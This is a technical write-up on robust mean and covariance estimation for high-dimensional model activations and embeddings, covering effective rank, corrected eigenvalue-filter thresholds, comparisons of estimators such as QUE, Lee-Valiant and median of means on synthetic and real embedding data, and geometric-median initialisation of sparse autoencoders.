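The effective rank can also replace d when the inliers aren't Gaussian. Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy cite estimators that achieve this for sub-Gaussian data and for data with bounded variance, with the same dependence on ε as the earlier guarantees.

For covariance estimation, Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy (2023), in *Covariance Estimation*, assume that the p-th moment in each direction is bounded relative to the variance, for some p of at least 4. Their error, in the direction where it is largest, is of order

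λ × (√((r + log(1/β))/n) + ε^(1−2/p)).

The contamination term is √ε for p = 4 and approaches ε log(1/ε) for sub-Gaussian data. These bounds don't cover how to compute the estimator.

*Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints* (Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov, 2026) describes later work by Novikov and others that drops moment assumptions. One method adapts a filter to estimate the mean of any symmetric distribution. Another estimates the covariance of elliptical data, which include Gaussian vectors each multiplied by a random factor. Elliptical data resemble the protein-model activations in the previous section, whose heavy tails probably came from variation in their distance from the mean. But the covariance method needs more than d²/ε² samples, which is as impractical as the number required by the earlier guarantee for Gaussians with unknown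 covariance.

### An example with one large variance

The table shows how the effective rank affects the bound by comparing the spectrum with one variance of 400 to one with equal variances, for n = 800, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%. The table leaves out the bound's constant.

| | All variances 1 | One variance of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 4,096 | 4,495 |
| Effective rank | 4,096 | 11 |
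| Sampling term | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Confidence term | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| Contamination term | 0.1 | 2 |

The sampling error is slightly larger than when the variances were equal, because the other 4,095 directions contribute as much noise as before. This is true even though 800 samples and an effective rank of 11 suggest about 70 samples per dimension. The contamination term is 20 times larger, because an adversary can now hide outliers in a direction where good samples routinely lie 20 units from the mean.

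The effective rank is low here because the largest variance rose while the total hardly changed. The estimate's error is 2.4 units, which is small compared with the largest standard deviation of 20. If all 4,096 directions had variance 400, the sampling error would be 45. A low effective rank therefore makes the error small relative to the largest standard deviation, but not necessarily in absolute terms, because the total variance determines the absolute sampling error.

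If the covariance is unknown, the guarantee is even weaker. Its contamination term is 20 × √0.1, or about 6.3. A typical inlier lies about √4,495 ≈ 67 units from the mean, so a tight cluster of outliers at that distance would shift the plain sample mean by about 6.7. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee is therefore barely better than the plain mean's error on such a cluster.

When the variances are more unequal, corruption also overtakes sampling noise as the larger part of the achievable error at a smaller sample size. The ratio of the contamination term to the sampling term is ε√(n/r), which exceeds 1 when n is above r/ε². At ε = 0.1, this threshold is about 410,000 samples if all 4,096 variances are equal, 3,500 at Llama's effective rank of 35, and 100 when one direction holds nearly all the variance.

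### When ordinary distance misleads

All these errors are ordinary distances, which count a one-unit error equally in every direction. In the example, suppose one estimate is off by 2 along the direction of variance 400, and another is off by 0.5 along a direction of variance 1. In ordinary distance, the first error is four times as large. In standard deviations, the first estimate is off by 0.1 and the second by 0.5. If the second direction separates true statements from false ones, the second estimate may be less useful despite its smaller ordinary error.

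In real models, a direction that carries useful information can have much less variance than another direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared the direction that best separates true from false statements with the perpendicular direction that has the most variance. On three tasks, the truth direction accounted for only 0.5% to 1% of the variance, while the other direction accounted for 28% to 36%. On four other tasks, the truth direction accounted for more, between 3% and 29%.

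Quemy pushed activations in the last layer of GPT-2 small by the same distance in different directions and measured the change in the predicted probabilities of the next token. Pushes along the eight directions of largest variance changed the predictions about a fifth as much as pushes in random directions. Pushes along eight directions chosen for their influence on the output had about 50 times the effect of those along the high-variance directions.

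High-variance directions can be important. Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's component along the most variable direction with that component's average. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61. Replacing it with the average for the same token position left the loss at 2.60, so the model apparently needs this direction mainly to mark certain positions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, even using the position average raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44.

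Single coordinates can matter too. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer of Qwen3-8B. Zeroing the most important coordinate lowered accuracy by 51 percentage points on average across exam subjects. But zeroing a coordinate removes its mean as well as its variation, and Quemy argues that models often rely on the mean. Roh and colleagues also found that steering only the coordinates with large activations beat steering all coordinates in 34 of 57 subjects. An error in those coordinates could therefore affect a steering vector.

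Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy note that when every error is measured in standard deviations, guarantees must depend on d. For clean data, the sampling error is then √(d/n) whatever the spectrum, or 2.3 in the example, so a low effective rank doesn't reduce it. A small variance also doesn't prove that a direction is useful. The most relevant test is how the error affects the task, such as how well a steering vector works.

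### What covariance shrinkage can repair

With fewer samples than dimensions, some directions have zero sample variance, because a covariance matrix computed from n samples has rank at most n − 1 (*Intention Collapse*, 2026). At n = 800 and d = 4,096, there are at least 3,297 such directions, and whitening would divide by zero in each of them.

Covariance shrinkage replaces the sample covariance S with a compromise between S and a simpler matrix. A common choice is

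(1 − a)S + a(V/d)I,

where a is between 0 and 1, V/d is the average variance per direction and I is the identity matrix. This pulls every eigenvalue towards the average. It gives the empty directions a positive variance and lowers the estimates that were too high by chance, so the analyst can whiten the data without extreme rescaling.

Shrinkage works well when a few directions have large variances and the rest have nearly equal ones. In the example, 800 clean samples are enough to estimate the direction of variance 400 to within about 7 degrees. Shrinkage can keep most of that variance while treating the variances in the remaining directions as roughly equal, which is accurate here.

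This kind of shrinkage can't recover differences among the other directions that the sample doesn't reveal. If two directions both have zero sample variance, it assigns them the same value even if one truly varies ten times as much as the other. It also doesn't correct the directions themselves, since adding a multiple of the identity leaves every eigenvector unchanged. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports that with 200 samples from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the 128 leading directions computed from gradients were not stable between two halves of the data. Activations could have the same problem.

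Shrinkage also doesn't identify outliers. Suppose the example's data contain the cluster from earlier sections, with 80 outliers 64 units from the mean in a direction of variance 1. The sample covariance then has two large eigenvalues, about 370 from the outliers and near 400 from the inliers. Shrinkage reduces both by nearly the same proportion. Whitening with the shrunken covariance makes the outliers look ordinary, because it treats the variance they caused as if it came from the inliers.

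*Robust Estimation of Covariance Matrices* (Minsker and Wang, 2022) combines shrinkage with a correction for outliers. The method takes differences between pairs of samples, which cancels the shared mean. It then fits one covariance matrix to all the pairs, with a penalty on large eigenvalues and a separate correction for each pair to account for outliers. It is designed for d larger than n and for covariance matrices that are close to low rank.

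The contamination term in their bound is of order (log n + r)ελ. With n = 800, r = 11 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1.8 times the largest variance, which is more than the error from estimating zero. At ε = 0.01 it falls to about 0.18λ, or 72. That might be accurate enough to identify the direction with variance 400, but not nearly accurate enough to whiten the directions with variance 1.

Whitening can lower performance even when the covariance is estimated from plenty of data. Ren and colleagues estimated the covariance from 100,000 sentences, far more than the number of dimensions, but fully whitening the embeddings lowered average benchmark scores in all five models, by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Whitening gives the least variable directions as much weight as the most variable ones, which can amplify noise. A mean estimator can avoid this harm by using the whitened data only to choose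 which samples to keep, then averaging those samples in their original units.

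## What goes wrong when there are fewer samples than dimensions?

With few samples per dimension, clean data start to look corrupted because chance alone produces directions of high variance. An eigenvalue filter that doesn't allow for this deletes good samples until almost none remain. Anderson and Phillips fixed the problem by raising one threshold. On synthetic Gaussian data, the corrected methods came close to the inlier mean, even with more dimensions than samples. The inlier mean can still differ from the true mean because of sampling noise.

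### Samples per dimension in practice

The guarantee for Gaussian data needs on the order of d/ε² samples, or 100 per dimension at ε = 0.1. The table shows how far typical experiments fall short. Its last column gives the largest eigenvalue we would expect in the sample covariance of clean standard Gaussian data of the same size, where the true variance is 1 in every direction.

| Data | n | d | n/d | Largest eigenvalue if clean and Gaussian |
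|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with "field", MiniLM | 400 | 384 | 1.04 | 3.9 |
| Sentences with "field", T5 | 400 | 512 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| Sentences with "field", BERT and ALBERT | 400 | 768 | 0.52 | 5.7 |
| Cat and dog images, ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 2,048 | 0.49 | 5.9 |
| Single words, GloVe | 100 | 300 | 0.33 | 7.5 |
| Steering examples | 800 | 4,096 | 0.20 | 10.6 |

The first five rows come from Anderson and Phillips. MiniLM, T5, BERT and ALBERT are small language models, and ResNet-50 is an image classifier. GloVe gives each word the same vector in every context, so its vectors aren't activations in the usual sense. The last row comes from Anderson and colleagues, who give 4,096 as an example of a language model's width. Even the larger steering dataset they tried has fewer than three samples per dimension.

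### Why clean data look corrupted

The variance of 500 standard Gaussian samples along a direction chosen in advance is typically within about 0.06 of 1. But the filter uses the data to choose its direction, and there are so many directions in 500 dimensions that the samples happen to spread much more widely along some of them.

When d is larger than n, the effect must be large. In the running example, 800 clean samples in 4,096 dimensions have a total variance of about 4,096. After centring, they span only 799 directions, so the average variance in those directions is about 5.1, and the largest eigenvalue is at least as large as this average.

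Random matrix theory shows that, as n and d grow in a fixed ratio, the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample covariance fill the interval from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². This interval runs from 0 to 4 at n = d, and from 1.6 to 10.6 in the running example. The same limits apply to much non-Gaussian data. Vershynin (2010), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, states the result for any table of independent entries with mean zero, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment.

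### How the filter fails

The usual detection threshold, 1 + 3τ log(1/τ), is 1.69 at τ = 0.1. Clean Gaussian data stay below it only if there are at least 11 samples per dimension, or about 45,000 samples when d = 4,096. An analyst who expects less corruption needs more data, because the threshold is lower when τ is smaller. At τ = 0.01, the threshold is 1.14, which requires about 220 samples per dimension.

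Suppose n = d = 500 and the data are clean. The largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance is about 4, so the data fail the test, and the filter projects the samples onto the top eigenvector. The projections follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 2, but the filter assumes a standard deviation of 1. About 13% of the projections lie more than three units from the centre, where the filter expects about 0.3%, so it removes the most distant samples even though they are clean.

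Removing those samples doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining ones have high variance in many other directions. It also raises the ratio d/n. For 400 fresh samples in 500 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue would be about 4.5. Anderson and Phillips found that the filter and QUE, which used the same threshold, kept deleting samples until very few remained.

With a tenth of the samples corrupted, the filter's error was 13.49, compared with 2.47 for the plain sample mean. Averaging three clean samples would give about the same error as the filter. QUE's error was 20.81, close to the distance between a typical sample and the true mean, which was 22.4. Most earlier experiments used far more samples than dimensions, and this problem doesn't arise in that setting.

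### The corrected threshold

Anderson and Phillips replace the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

where t is a safety margin that they set to 10. At n = d = 500 the new threshold is about 6. As n grows relative to d, it falls towards 1.

The proof starts from a bound in Vershynin's notes. Let A be an n-by-d matrix with independent standard normal entries. Its largest singular value is the maximum of uᵀAv over all unit vectors u and v. Squaring this maximum and dividing by n gives the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance computed with the true mean.

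Each uᵀAv is a Gaussian variable, but the correlations between these variables are complicated, so the proof compares them with a simpler family, g·u + h·v, where g and h are random vectors of n and d standard normal numbers. Any two members of the simpler family differ by at least as much, on average, as the corresponding members of the original. Slepian's inequality then implies that the simpler family has at least as large an expected maximum. Its maximum occurs when u points along g and v along h, and equals the length of g plus the length of h. These lengths average at most √n and √d.

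The expected largest singular value is therefore at most √n + √d. The largest singular value exceeds its expectation by more than t with probability at most e^(−t²/2), because small changes to the entries of A can change it only slightly. Squaring √n + √d + t and dividing by n gives the threshold.

In practice, the analyst subtracts the sample mean because the true mean is unknown. Anderson and Phillips add a term for the difference between the two means, then treat it as part of the safety margin. Their term is too small by a factor of √n, because the difference shifts all n rows of the table. The threshold is still valid because subtracting the sample mean is a projection, which can't increase the largest singular value.

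The margin of 10 is larger than necessary. The same argument gives a success probability of 99.9% at t = 4, which would lower the threshold at n = d = 500 from 6.0 to 4.7.

### Outliers that the new threshold misses

A higher threshold lets more outliers through. Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, summarise a classical result that shows how many. Suppose one direction has variance 1 + θ and all the others have variance 1. If θ is larger than √(d/n), the largest sample eigenvalue settles near

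(1 + θ)(1 + d/(nθ)),

which is above the range for clean data. If θ is smaller than √(d/n), the largest eigenvalue stays at (1 + √(d/n))² and contains no information about θ.

This limit applies approximately to a cluster of outliers. At ε = 0.1, a cluster that shifts the mean by s adds about 9s² to the variance in one direction. In the running example, √(d/n) is 2.26, so a cluster that shifts the mean by less than 0.5 has no detectable effect on the largest eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue crosses the corrected threshold of 13.1 when the shift reaches about 0.8.

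Both shifts are well below the sampling error of 2.3. More generally, when d is at least n and outliers are a minority, a cluster too weak to affect the largest eigenvalue shifts the mean by less than the sampling error. The higher threshold therefore reduces accuracy only slightly where it is needed.

### Results on synthetic Gaussian data

Anderson and Phillips tested the corrected methods on Gaussian inliers with variance 1 in every direction. They measured each estimate's distance from the true mean and averaged it over five runs. The table gives their results with a tenth of the samples corrupted and τ set to that fraction.

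| Estimator | Error at n = 500, d = 500 | Error at n = 200, d = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Eigenvalue filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Eigenvalue filter, corrected | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| QUE, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| QUE, corrected | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| ℓp minimisation, original threshold | 1.62 | 5.62 |
| ℓp minimisation, corrected | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| PGD | 1.08 | 1.68 |
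| LRV | 1.14 | 1.76 |

In 500 dimensions, the mean of 450 inliers has an expected error of √(500/450), or 1.05, and the mean of 180 inliers has one of 1.67. The best estimators are therefore about as accurate as the mean of the inliers alone. PGD and LRV needed no correction because neither compares an eigenvalue with a fixed threshold.

ℓp minimisation chooses weights for the samples by solving a series of large optimisation problems. The correction helped it too, but it took about 20 minutes per estimate at n = 500, while the corrected filter took 0.2 seconds.

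When Anderson and Phillips increased the sample size n, the original filter and QUE abruptly began to work and then matched the corrected versions. On clean data, no estimator noticeably beat the sample mean.

### Other kinds of outliers

Anderson and Phillips varied the outliers to check that these results didn't depend on one convenient arrangement. They tried:

- a single tight cluster about as far from the mean as a typical inlier, and two such clusters 75 degrees apart;
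- outliers with every coordinate between 0 and 2 units above the true mean, where inlier values are common;
- a mixture designed by Diakonikolas and colleagues, in which half the outliers differ from the mean by −1 or 0 in each coordinate, and the other half differ by −1 in nearly every coordinate but sometimes by 11 in the first;
- clusters 10 and 20 times as far out as a typical inlier, alone or combined with subtler outliers.

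The corrected filter, corrected QUE, PGD and LRV did best on all of these. LRV got worse as the share of very distant outliers grew, and PGD became more erratic. Anderson and Phillips suggest removing the obvious outliers first.

The simplified Lee-Valiant estimator's accuracy depended much more on where the outliers were. It nearly matched the inlier mean when they were very far out, but did much worse on the single cluster of outliers at the same distance as the inliers. This fits the earlier analysis of how it works. On the subtler outliers, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise estimators were generally no better than the sample mean, and some were worse at high levels of corruption.

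### When the variances are unknown

The tests so far gave the filter and QUE the correct covariance. In another set of tests, Anderson and Phillips used Gaussian inliers with variances that fell evenly from 25 to 0.1 across the coordinates, and rescaled the data only by the average variance. QUE and PGD still nearly matched the inlier mean's error. The filter did slightly worse, and for some kinds of outliers its error didn't converge to that of the inlier mean as n increased.

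The large safety margin probably helped. After rescaling, the largest variance is about 2, and random matrix theory predicts that the largest eigenvalue of clean data is about 4.9 when n = d. Clean data therefore passes the threshold of 6.0 but would fail the threshold of 4.7 set by t = 4.

These variances are also much more equal than those of activations. With d = 500, their effective rank is about 250, compared with 35 for Llama-3.1-8B even without the first token of each text. In 4,096 dimensions, an effective rank of 35 means the largest variance is 117 times the average. At n = 800, the corrected threshold is 13.1, so clean data with that spectrum would fail the test by a wide margin, because the correction allows for sampling noise but not for strongly unequal variances.

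### Deleted inliers

When Anderson and Phillips deleted the 10% of inliers farthest out in one direction, no estimator beat the sample mean. The corrected filter, corrected QUE, PGD, LRV and the geometric median nearly matched it. Median of means was notably worse, and the coordinate-wise median was worse still. The simplified Lee-Valiant estimator and the trimmed mean lost accuracy as more inliers were deleted.

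The deletion lowers the variance in that direction from 1 to about 0.71, so there is nothing for the covariance methods to correct. The resulting shift of about 0.2 does little damage because it is well below the sampling error of about 1 at n = d = 500.

### The error that remains

For standard Gaussian data, the mean of n inliers has an error of about √(d/n), and no estimator in these tests reliably did better. Removing outliers doesn't make the remaining samples more informative. Halving the error requires four times as many inliers.

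LRV appeared to be an exception in some tests. Its error was sometimes slightly lower than the inlier mean's in high dimensions, but the difference was within one standard deviation. It also clearly beat the inlier mean when Anderson and Phillips made the variance of the inliers very large in every direction, but this result is hard to interpret. Scaling the inliers and outliers by the same factor should scale LRV's error by that factor too, so its rank among the estimators shouldn't change. In at least one of these tests, the outliers moved farther away as the inliers spread out, but kept the same spread around their own centre. The result may therefore come from the simulated outliers or from the code.

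Prior knowledge can reduce sampling error. The James-Stein estimator, for example, moves the sample mean towards a guess chosen in advance. This reduces the error substantially only if the guess is not much farther from the true mean than the sample mean is. None of the estimators tested here uses such a guess.

The sampling error also limits how much robust estimation can help. Corrected QUE reduced the sample mean's error by 58% at n = 500 but by only 38% at n = 200, because the outliers caused the same shift while the noise was larger. If the running example's inliers were standard Gaussian, removing the cluster would still reduce the error from about 6.8 to 2.4, even with five dimensions per sample. Robust estimation can therefore help when there are fewer samples than dimensions, but it can't achieve the small errors that the theorems guarantee for larger samples.

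### A parallel in regression

Statisticians had already found that the best robust method can change when the dimension is comparable to the sample size. Linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of p measurements, called predictors. Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors, while least absolute deviations minimises the sum of absolute errors, which makes it less sensitive to extreme errors. In classical theory, least absolute deviations is the better method when the random errors in the outcomes follow a Laplace distribution.

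El Karoui, Yu and co-authors showed that this advice assumes p is much smaller than n, a result Yu describes in *Stability* (2013). With random Gaussian predictors and Laplace errors, least squares becomes the more accurate method once p/n exceeds about 0.3. Simulations with predictors from a brain-imaging experiment gave the same result.

We can't observe the random errors directly. When we use the fitted weights to predict a new outcome, the prediction error is the outcome's own random error plus an error from the inaccurate weights. This second error is Gaussian and grows with p/n. Once it is large enough, the sum looks more Gaussian than Laplace, and least squares is the best method for Gaussian errors. Sampling noise thus makes it harder to detect the extreme values that the robust method is meant to handle, as it does with weak clusters in the eigenvalue filter.

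The best choice is often a method other than the two standard ones, least squares and least absolute deviations. *High-dimensional regression* (Bean, 2013) presents a loss function (the penalty a method assigns to each error) that changes with p/n. For Laplace errors, it outperforms both standard methods at every ratio between 0 and 1, but computing it requires knowing the distribution of the errors. *Error estimation and adaptive tuning for unregularized robust M-estimator* (2023) develops a way to choose a robust loss from the data alone, even when the errors have no finite variance.

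These regression results assume fewer predictors than samples and no adversary, so we can't use them to choose a mean estimator for activations. Yu also notes that the mathematical argument depends on random predictors and fails for some fixed experimental designs.

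## Which estimators recover the mean of contaminated embeddings?

On embeddings from real models, QUE recovered the inlier mean most reliably, but only with an added limit on how many samples it could delete. The Lee-Valiant estimator and median of means also helped on language model embeddings. Eigenvalue filtering, one of the best methods on Gaussian data, usually did much worse than the sample mean. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anderson and Phillips, who also tested synthetic data that departs from a Gaussian in known ways.

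### Synthetic data that is not Gaussian

Anderson and Phillips tried four kinds of inliers, each with outliers in one tight cluster. By default, n = d = 500 and a tenth of the samples were corrupted. The filter and QUE used the corrected threshold and rescaled the data by its average variance.

With Laplace and Poisson inliers, QUE, PGD and the filter nearly matched the inlier mean, as they had on Gaussian data. These tests were mild because the coordinates were independent, which left most projections nearly Gaussian.

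Student's t-distribution with ν = 3 is a harder test. Its kurtosis is infinite, and its tails are heavier than those *Learning from Students* fitted to language models, where ν averaged 4.5 or more. QUE, the filter, PGD and LRV all had lower errors than the inlier mean, especially with few samples or many dimensions. The filter and LRV consistently beat QUE, whose error was erratic in some settings.

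An estimator can beat the inlier mean here because the mean is a poor estimator for such data. Each sample is a Gaussian vector multiplied by its own random factor, so the samples with large factors lie far out and contribute most of the noise. With 450 inliers in 500 dimensions, the inlier mean has a typical error of about 1.8. Weighting each sample according to its distance could reduce that to about 1.05. Deleting the most distant samples achieves part of this reduction and causes little bias, because those samples lie evenly around the true mean.

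A mixture of three Gaussians changed the ranking most. The three groups were centred on a line, one at the true mean and one 22.4 units to either side. The outliers were centred 44.7 units out on the same line, so they looked like a fourth group, only smaller and tighter. QUE was no longer the best method, and its error jumped at moderate levels of corruption in lower dimensions. The filter, PGD and LRV got much worse as corruption increased. Anderson and Phillips suggest that these three methods may have removed one of the inlier groups entirely.

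LRV nevertheless had the lowest error, below even the inlier mean's, until corruption exceeded 20%. This is probably because of how the groups are arranged. LRV finishes by taking a median in the last one or two directions, which here include the line through the groups because it has by far the largest variance. A median along that line stays inside the middle group as long as outliers make up less than 25% of the data. The inlier mean is less stable because it moves whenever one outer group happens to have more samples than the other.

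### Four hundred sentences about fields

In the main test on language models, Anderson and Phillips asked ChatGPT-4o for 400 sentences in which "field" means open land and 400 in which it means a branch of study. They ran the sentences through MiniLM, T5, BERT and ALBERT, and took each model's last-layer activation for "field" as the word's embedding. The embeddings have 384 to 768 dimensions.

The sentences are less varied than 400 independent samples would be. ChatGPT wrote them in batches, and at first it reused the same field of study so often that Anderson and Phillips told it to stop. Two of the first dozen sentences about land begin with "The field stretched out".

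They first tested the estimators on the land sentences alone. Because the true mean was unknown, they left out one embedding, estimated the mean from the rest, and measured the distance from the estimate to the omitted embedding. They repeated this for every embedding and averaged the smallest 90% of the distances.

No estimator clearly beat the sample mean on this clean data. QUE, with its stopping rule, nearly matched it on all four models, and so did most of the simpler methods. The coordinate-wise median and LRV were noticeably worse on every model except MiniLM. The filter was much worse on all four.

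This measure is not very sensitive, so the visible failures must have been large. An embedding's distance from the estimate depends mostly on how spread out the embeddings are. For standard Gaussian data in 768 dimensions, a perfect estimate would be about 27.7 units from a typical sample. An estimate off by 2 units would raise that distance by only 0.3%, and one off by 5 units by 1.6%. Small differences between the other estimators could easily have gone unnoticed.

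### Mixing the two senses

For the corrupted test, Anderson and Phillips replaced up to 45% of the land embeddings with study embeddings, keeping n at 400. They set each estimator's τ to the true share of outliers and measured the distance from its estimate to the mean of all 400 land embeddings.

QUE was almost as accurate as the inlier mean on all four models. The simplified Lee-Valiant estimator did about as well on three of them. On the fourth, MiniLM, it fell behind as corruption increased, though it still beat the sample mean. Median of means was clearly better than the sample mean throughout.

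LRV had a much larger error than these three at low corruption. It beat the sample mean only at high corruption, and not consistently across models. It had also done badly on clean embeddings, so irregularities in the good data were probably shifting its estimate. The filter failed badly on every model.

When Anderson and Phillips swapped the two senses, making "study" the correct one, most results stayed the same. QUE still came close to the inlier mean in every case, but Lee-Valiant was clearly worse than the inlier mean on MiniLM at every level of corruption. Lee-Valiant's accuracy can therefore depend on which of two similar datasets contains the errors.

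The choice of target favors estimators that change clean data very little. The inliers come from the same 400 embeddings that define the target, so the sample mean has no error when there is no corruption. With 10% corruption, the inlier mean's error is about a third of what it would be if the target were the mean embedding of all possible sentences about fields of land. Reducing ordinary sampling noise would therefore lower an estimator's measured error very little.

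As in the Gaussian tests, median of means may have done well because the outliers were next to each other in the dataset. If so, shuffling the samples would remove most of its advantage.

### The rule that stops QUE

QUE normally deletes samples until the largest eigenvalue falls below the detection threshold. For real embeddings, Anderson and Phillips added a rule that stops QUE once it has deleted more than a fraction 2τ of the data and returns the mean of the remaining samples. With 400 samples and τ = 0.1, QUE deletes about 20 samples per round, so this rule stops it after about five rounds, with roughly 300 samples left.

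When the tests on MiniLM and BERT were repeated without the rule, QUE went from nearly matching the best available mean to being significantly worse than the sample mean, on both clean and corrupted data. Its results also varied much more between runs. In the Gaussian tests, the rule had almost never taken effect.

QUE's stopping test must therefore have failed to stop it on many of these datasets. We would expect this if the good embeddings have very unequal variances, because the largest eigenvalue can then stay above the threshold even after every outlier is gone. The procedure that worked was closer to deleting the highest-scoring samples up to a fixed share and averaging the rest than to the algorithm in the theorem.

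The same rule barely helped the filter, which still failed badly. Anderson and Phillips then tested whether the filter's Gaussian cutoff caused this failure by trying a random cutoff and a version that removes a fixed share τ/2 of the samples in each round, as QUE does. They say the fixed-share version differs from QUE only in how it scores samples.

On clean data, the fixed-share version solved most of the problem. It had the lowest error of any method tested on MiniLM and matched the sample mean on BERT. On corrupted data, all three versions of the filter were still worse than the sample mean, except at high levels of corruption, where the sample mean was about as bad. The Gaussian cutoff explains much of the filter's extra error on clean data, but the filter also deleted the wrong samples. Unlike QUE's scores, its scores didn't identify the study sentences.

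LRV showed a similar trade-off. Replacing its gradual weights with a hard cutoff that discards the fraction τ of samples farthest from the centre improved its results on clean embeddings. The cutoff worsened its results on mixed senses, except at low levels of corruption.

The stopping rule makes QUE depend more on τ. In synthetic tests with 20% corruption, QUE without the rule did well whatever the value of τ. With the rule, it did worse when τ was too low but not when τ was too high. If τ were 0.05, for example, QUE would stop soon after deleting 10% of the data, so almost half the outliers would remain even if every deleted point were an outlier. An analyst who uses the rule should therefore err on the high side when setting τ, although Anderson and Phillips checked this only on synthetic data.

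### Images and single words

Two more tests applied the same design to image and word embeddings. For images, Anderson and Phillips took 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and contaminated the cat images with dog images. They embedded the pictures with four image classifiers, including ResNet-50, whose embeddings have 2,048 dimensions. For words, they used GloVe vectors of 50 to 300 dimensions and contaminated 100 pleasant words with unpleasant ones, and vice versa.

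The table compares each estimator with the sample mean unless it says otherwise.

| Estimator | "Field" in four language models | Cats and dogs in four image models | Pleasant and unpleasant words in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUE with the stopping rule | Nearly matches the inlier mean | Nearly matches the inlier mean | Clearly better in 200 and 300 dimensions, but short of the inlier mean |
| Lee-Valiant, simplified | Nearly matches the inlier mean, except on MiniLM | No consistent gain | Better, but far from the inlier mean |
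| Median of means | Clearly better | Better | Mixed, and worse at very low corruption |
| LRV | Better only at high corruption | Similar, but worse at low corruption | Much worse at low corruption, slightly better at high |
| Trimmed mean | Slightly better | Much worse | Similar or slightly worse |
| Eigenvalue filtering | Much worse | Much worse | Similar, according to the detailed results |

Lee-Valiant lost most of its advantage outside the language models, possibly because it needs the outliers to be farther from the mean than most inliers. Embeddings of dog pictures may be no farther from the mean cat embedding than many cat embeddings are. The trimmed mean's poor results on images fit this explanation, since it also removes extreme values. Both methods did better on the study sentences.

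Word vectors were the hardest case for QUE. It was the best estimator in 200 and 300 dimensions, but never came close to the inlier mean. In 50 and 100 dimensions, other methods beat it, though it was no worse than the sample mean. A list of 100 words is a very small sample, and some words on the pleasant list may be unusual enough to look like outliers.

Anderson and Phillips report significant degradation for the filter on word vectors in their main text, but in their appendix they report that it matched the sample mean. A match wouldn't show that the filter worked, because their code returns the sample mean whenever the filter flags every sample as an outlier.

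No estimator significantly beat the sample mean on clean images, word lists, or sentences. Using QUE as a precaution did little harm in these tests.

### More data did not rescue the other methods

All the tests so far had few samples per dimension, which might explain the failures. To check this, Anderson and Phillips fixed the corruption of the cat images at 10% and increased the sample size from 100 to 5,000. For ResNet-18, whose embeddings have 512 dimensions, 5,000 samples is almost 10 per dimension.

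The ranking hardly changed. QUE and median of means were the only estimators that consistently beat the sample mean, and both came close to the inlier mean. PGD, LRV and Lee-Valiant stayed slightly worse than the sample mean. The filter, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean failed badly at every sample size.

The Gaussian guarantee requires d/ε² samples, ten times the five thousand used here, so this test doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. But on Gaussian data, the corrected filter, PGD and LRV nearly matched the inlier mean with one sample per dimension. Their failure here with ten times as many samples is strong evidence that the shape of the data was the problem.

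### How far the result extends

The language-model test covers one word in four small models from around 2018 to 2020. The image and word tests make it less likely that QUE succeeded only because of the word chosen, but they don't show how well QUE would work on a current model with thousands of dimensions.

Last-layer embeddings may also be easier for these estimators than the middle-layer activations that researchers usually use for steering. In several of the models discussed earlier, one direction held most of the variance in the middle layers but not in the last layer. Anderson and Phillips also took the activation at the word "field", which avoids most of the massive activations that occur on first tokens and punctuation.

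In every test, the outliers came from a second natural category, so they shared a direction. This should make them easier for a covariance method to find than errors scattered in many directions. The test is a good model of a dataset that mixes two topics or two senses of a word. It is less informative about a faulty generator that produces many unrelated kinds of text, or about an attacker who designs examples to avoid detection.

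Later tests on larger models gave a different ranking. Anderson and colleagues computed steering vectors for Llama, Mistral and OLMo models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and found that Lee-Valiant worked more consistently than QUE or median of means. The next section describes those experiments.

### The geometric median in sparse autoencoders

Researchers already use one robust centre, the geometric median, when they train sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. It usually subtracts a bias vector from the activation before computing how strongly each feature is present. Researchers use the geometric median as the starting value for this bias, which training then adjusts.

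*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) starts the bias at the geometric median of a sample of activations, and credits the practice to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). *Breaking the Block* (2025) does the same, computing the median with Weiszfeld's algorithm. The documentation for a current training library, OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, recommends the geometric median over a bias of zero because the median is less affected by skewed activations. *Gemma Scope* (2024) and a January 2025 recipe that Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread start their biases at zero instead.

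A poor starting value for the bias can leave many features permanently unused. Suppose the autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest of 8,192 features for each token. If the bias is far from the typical activation, subtracting it leaves a large constant offset, and the features that point along the offset are kept for every token. The rest are "dead" features, which never activate and so get no training signal. Training can correct the bias, but slowly. In three models with large offsets, Simon and colleagues found that the bias had moved less than 0.3% of the way to the mean after 100,000 steps.

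In 15 of 19 models, the geometric median and the ordinary mean were so close that it didn't matter which was used as the starting value. In the other four, a small fraction of tokens had extremely long activations, which made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. In three of those four models, these tokens also turned the mean sharply away from the typical token. The table gives the share of features that were dead before training began.

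| Model | Bias at zero | Bias at the mean | Bias at the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B (images) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (images) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
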